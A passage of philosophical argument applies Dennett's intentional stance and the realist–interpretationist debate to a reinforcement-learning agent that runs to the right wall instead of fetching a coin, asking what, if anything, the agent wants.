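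*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts much of Dennett's approach but holds that describing a system as having beliefs and desires is justified only when no single mechanism explains the same behaviour. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes that it is colder, but one simple mechanism explains everything it does, so the description adds nothing. The description is justified for an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, because no single mechanism covers just those cases.

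The coin agent is somewhere in between. It gets past many kinds of obstacles, but its run through the passable wall looks more like a fixed tendency to move right than an attempt to reach a place. If researchers found one simple circuit behind all its rightward movement, this condition would count against saying it wants to reach the end. Inner structure would then matter even to someone who mostly agrees with Dennett.

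The two sides come closest to agreeing about the missing coin. A realist would say that the agent has no belief about this coin and so no desire for it in particular. An interpretationist would point out that nothing the agent does depends on the coin, and would attribute only a desire to go right. Neither can yet say whether the agent would want the coin if it could recognise it. The realist expects a better encoder to reveal an existing fact about this, while the interpretationist may say that retraining produces a different agent.

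To interpret the value the agent places on the wall, realists can appeal to the reward predictor's function, but its history gives it two functions, so they may disagree among themselves. An interpretationist would look for behaviour that shows whether the agent wants reward or the wall. After touching a bare wall and getting no reward, an agent that wanted reward and could learn within an episode should start looking elsewhere, while one that wanted the wall should stay. If no possible behaviour could separate the two readings, an interpretationist would say that neither was more correct than the other.

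When Trinh and colleagues' agent asked for help because it was unsure what to do, it was most often at the far right wall. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realises there is no coin. But the agent may have been unsure only because the level had always ended there in training, so it had never had to act in that position for long.

Realists and interpretationists disagree most about the independent actor. A realist can say that the agent still estimates the coin's reward accurately, but a habit in the actor overrides the estimate. An interpretationist can answer that the agent doesn't want the coin, because the estimate doesn't explain anything the agent does. But if engineers trained the actor for longer on imagined coins, it might begin to fetch real ones, and the reward predictor would explain why. The interpretationist could count this learning as part of the agent's behaviour,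 but then whether the agent counts as wanting the coin would depend on how long a period of behaviour the observer considers.

Engineers could make this agent fetch the coin without changing any weights, by replacing its actor with a planner that uses the existing world model and reward predictor. A realist would say that an inner state had gained control of behaviour, while an interpretationist would say that there was now an agent with a new desire. Both would expect it to fetch the coin in the next level too.
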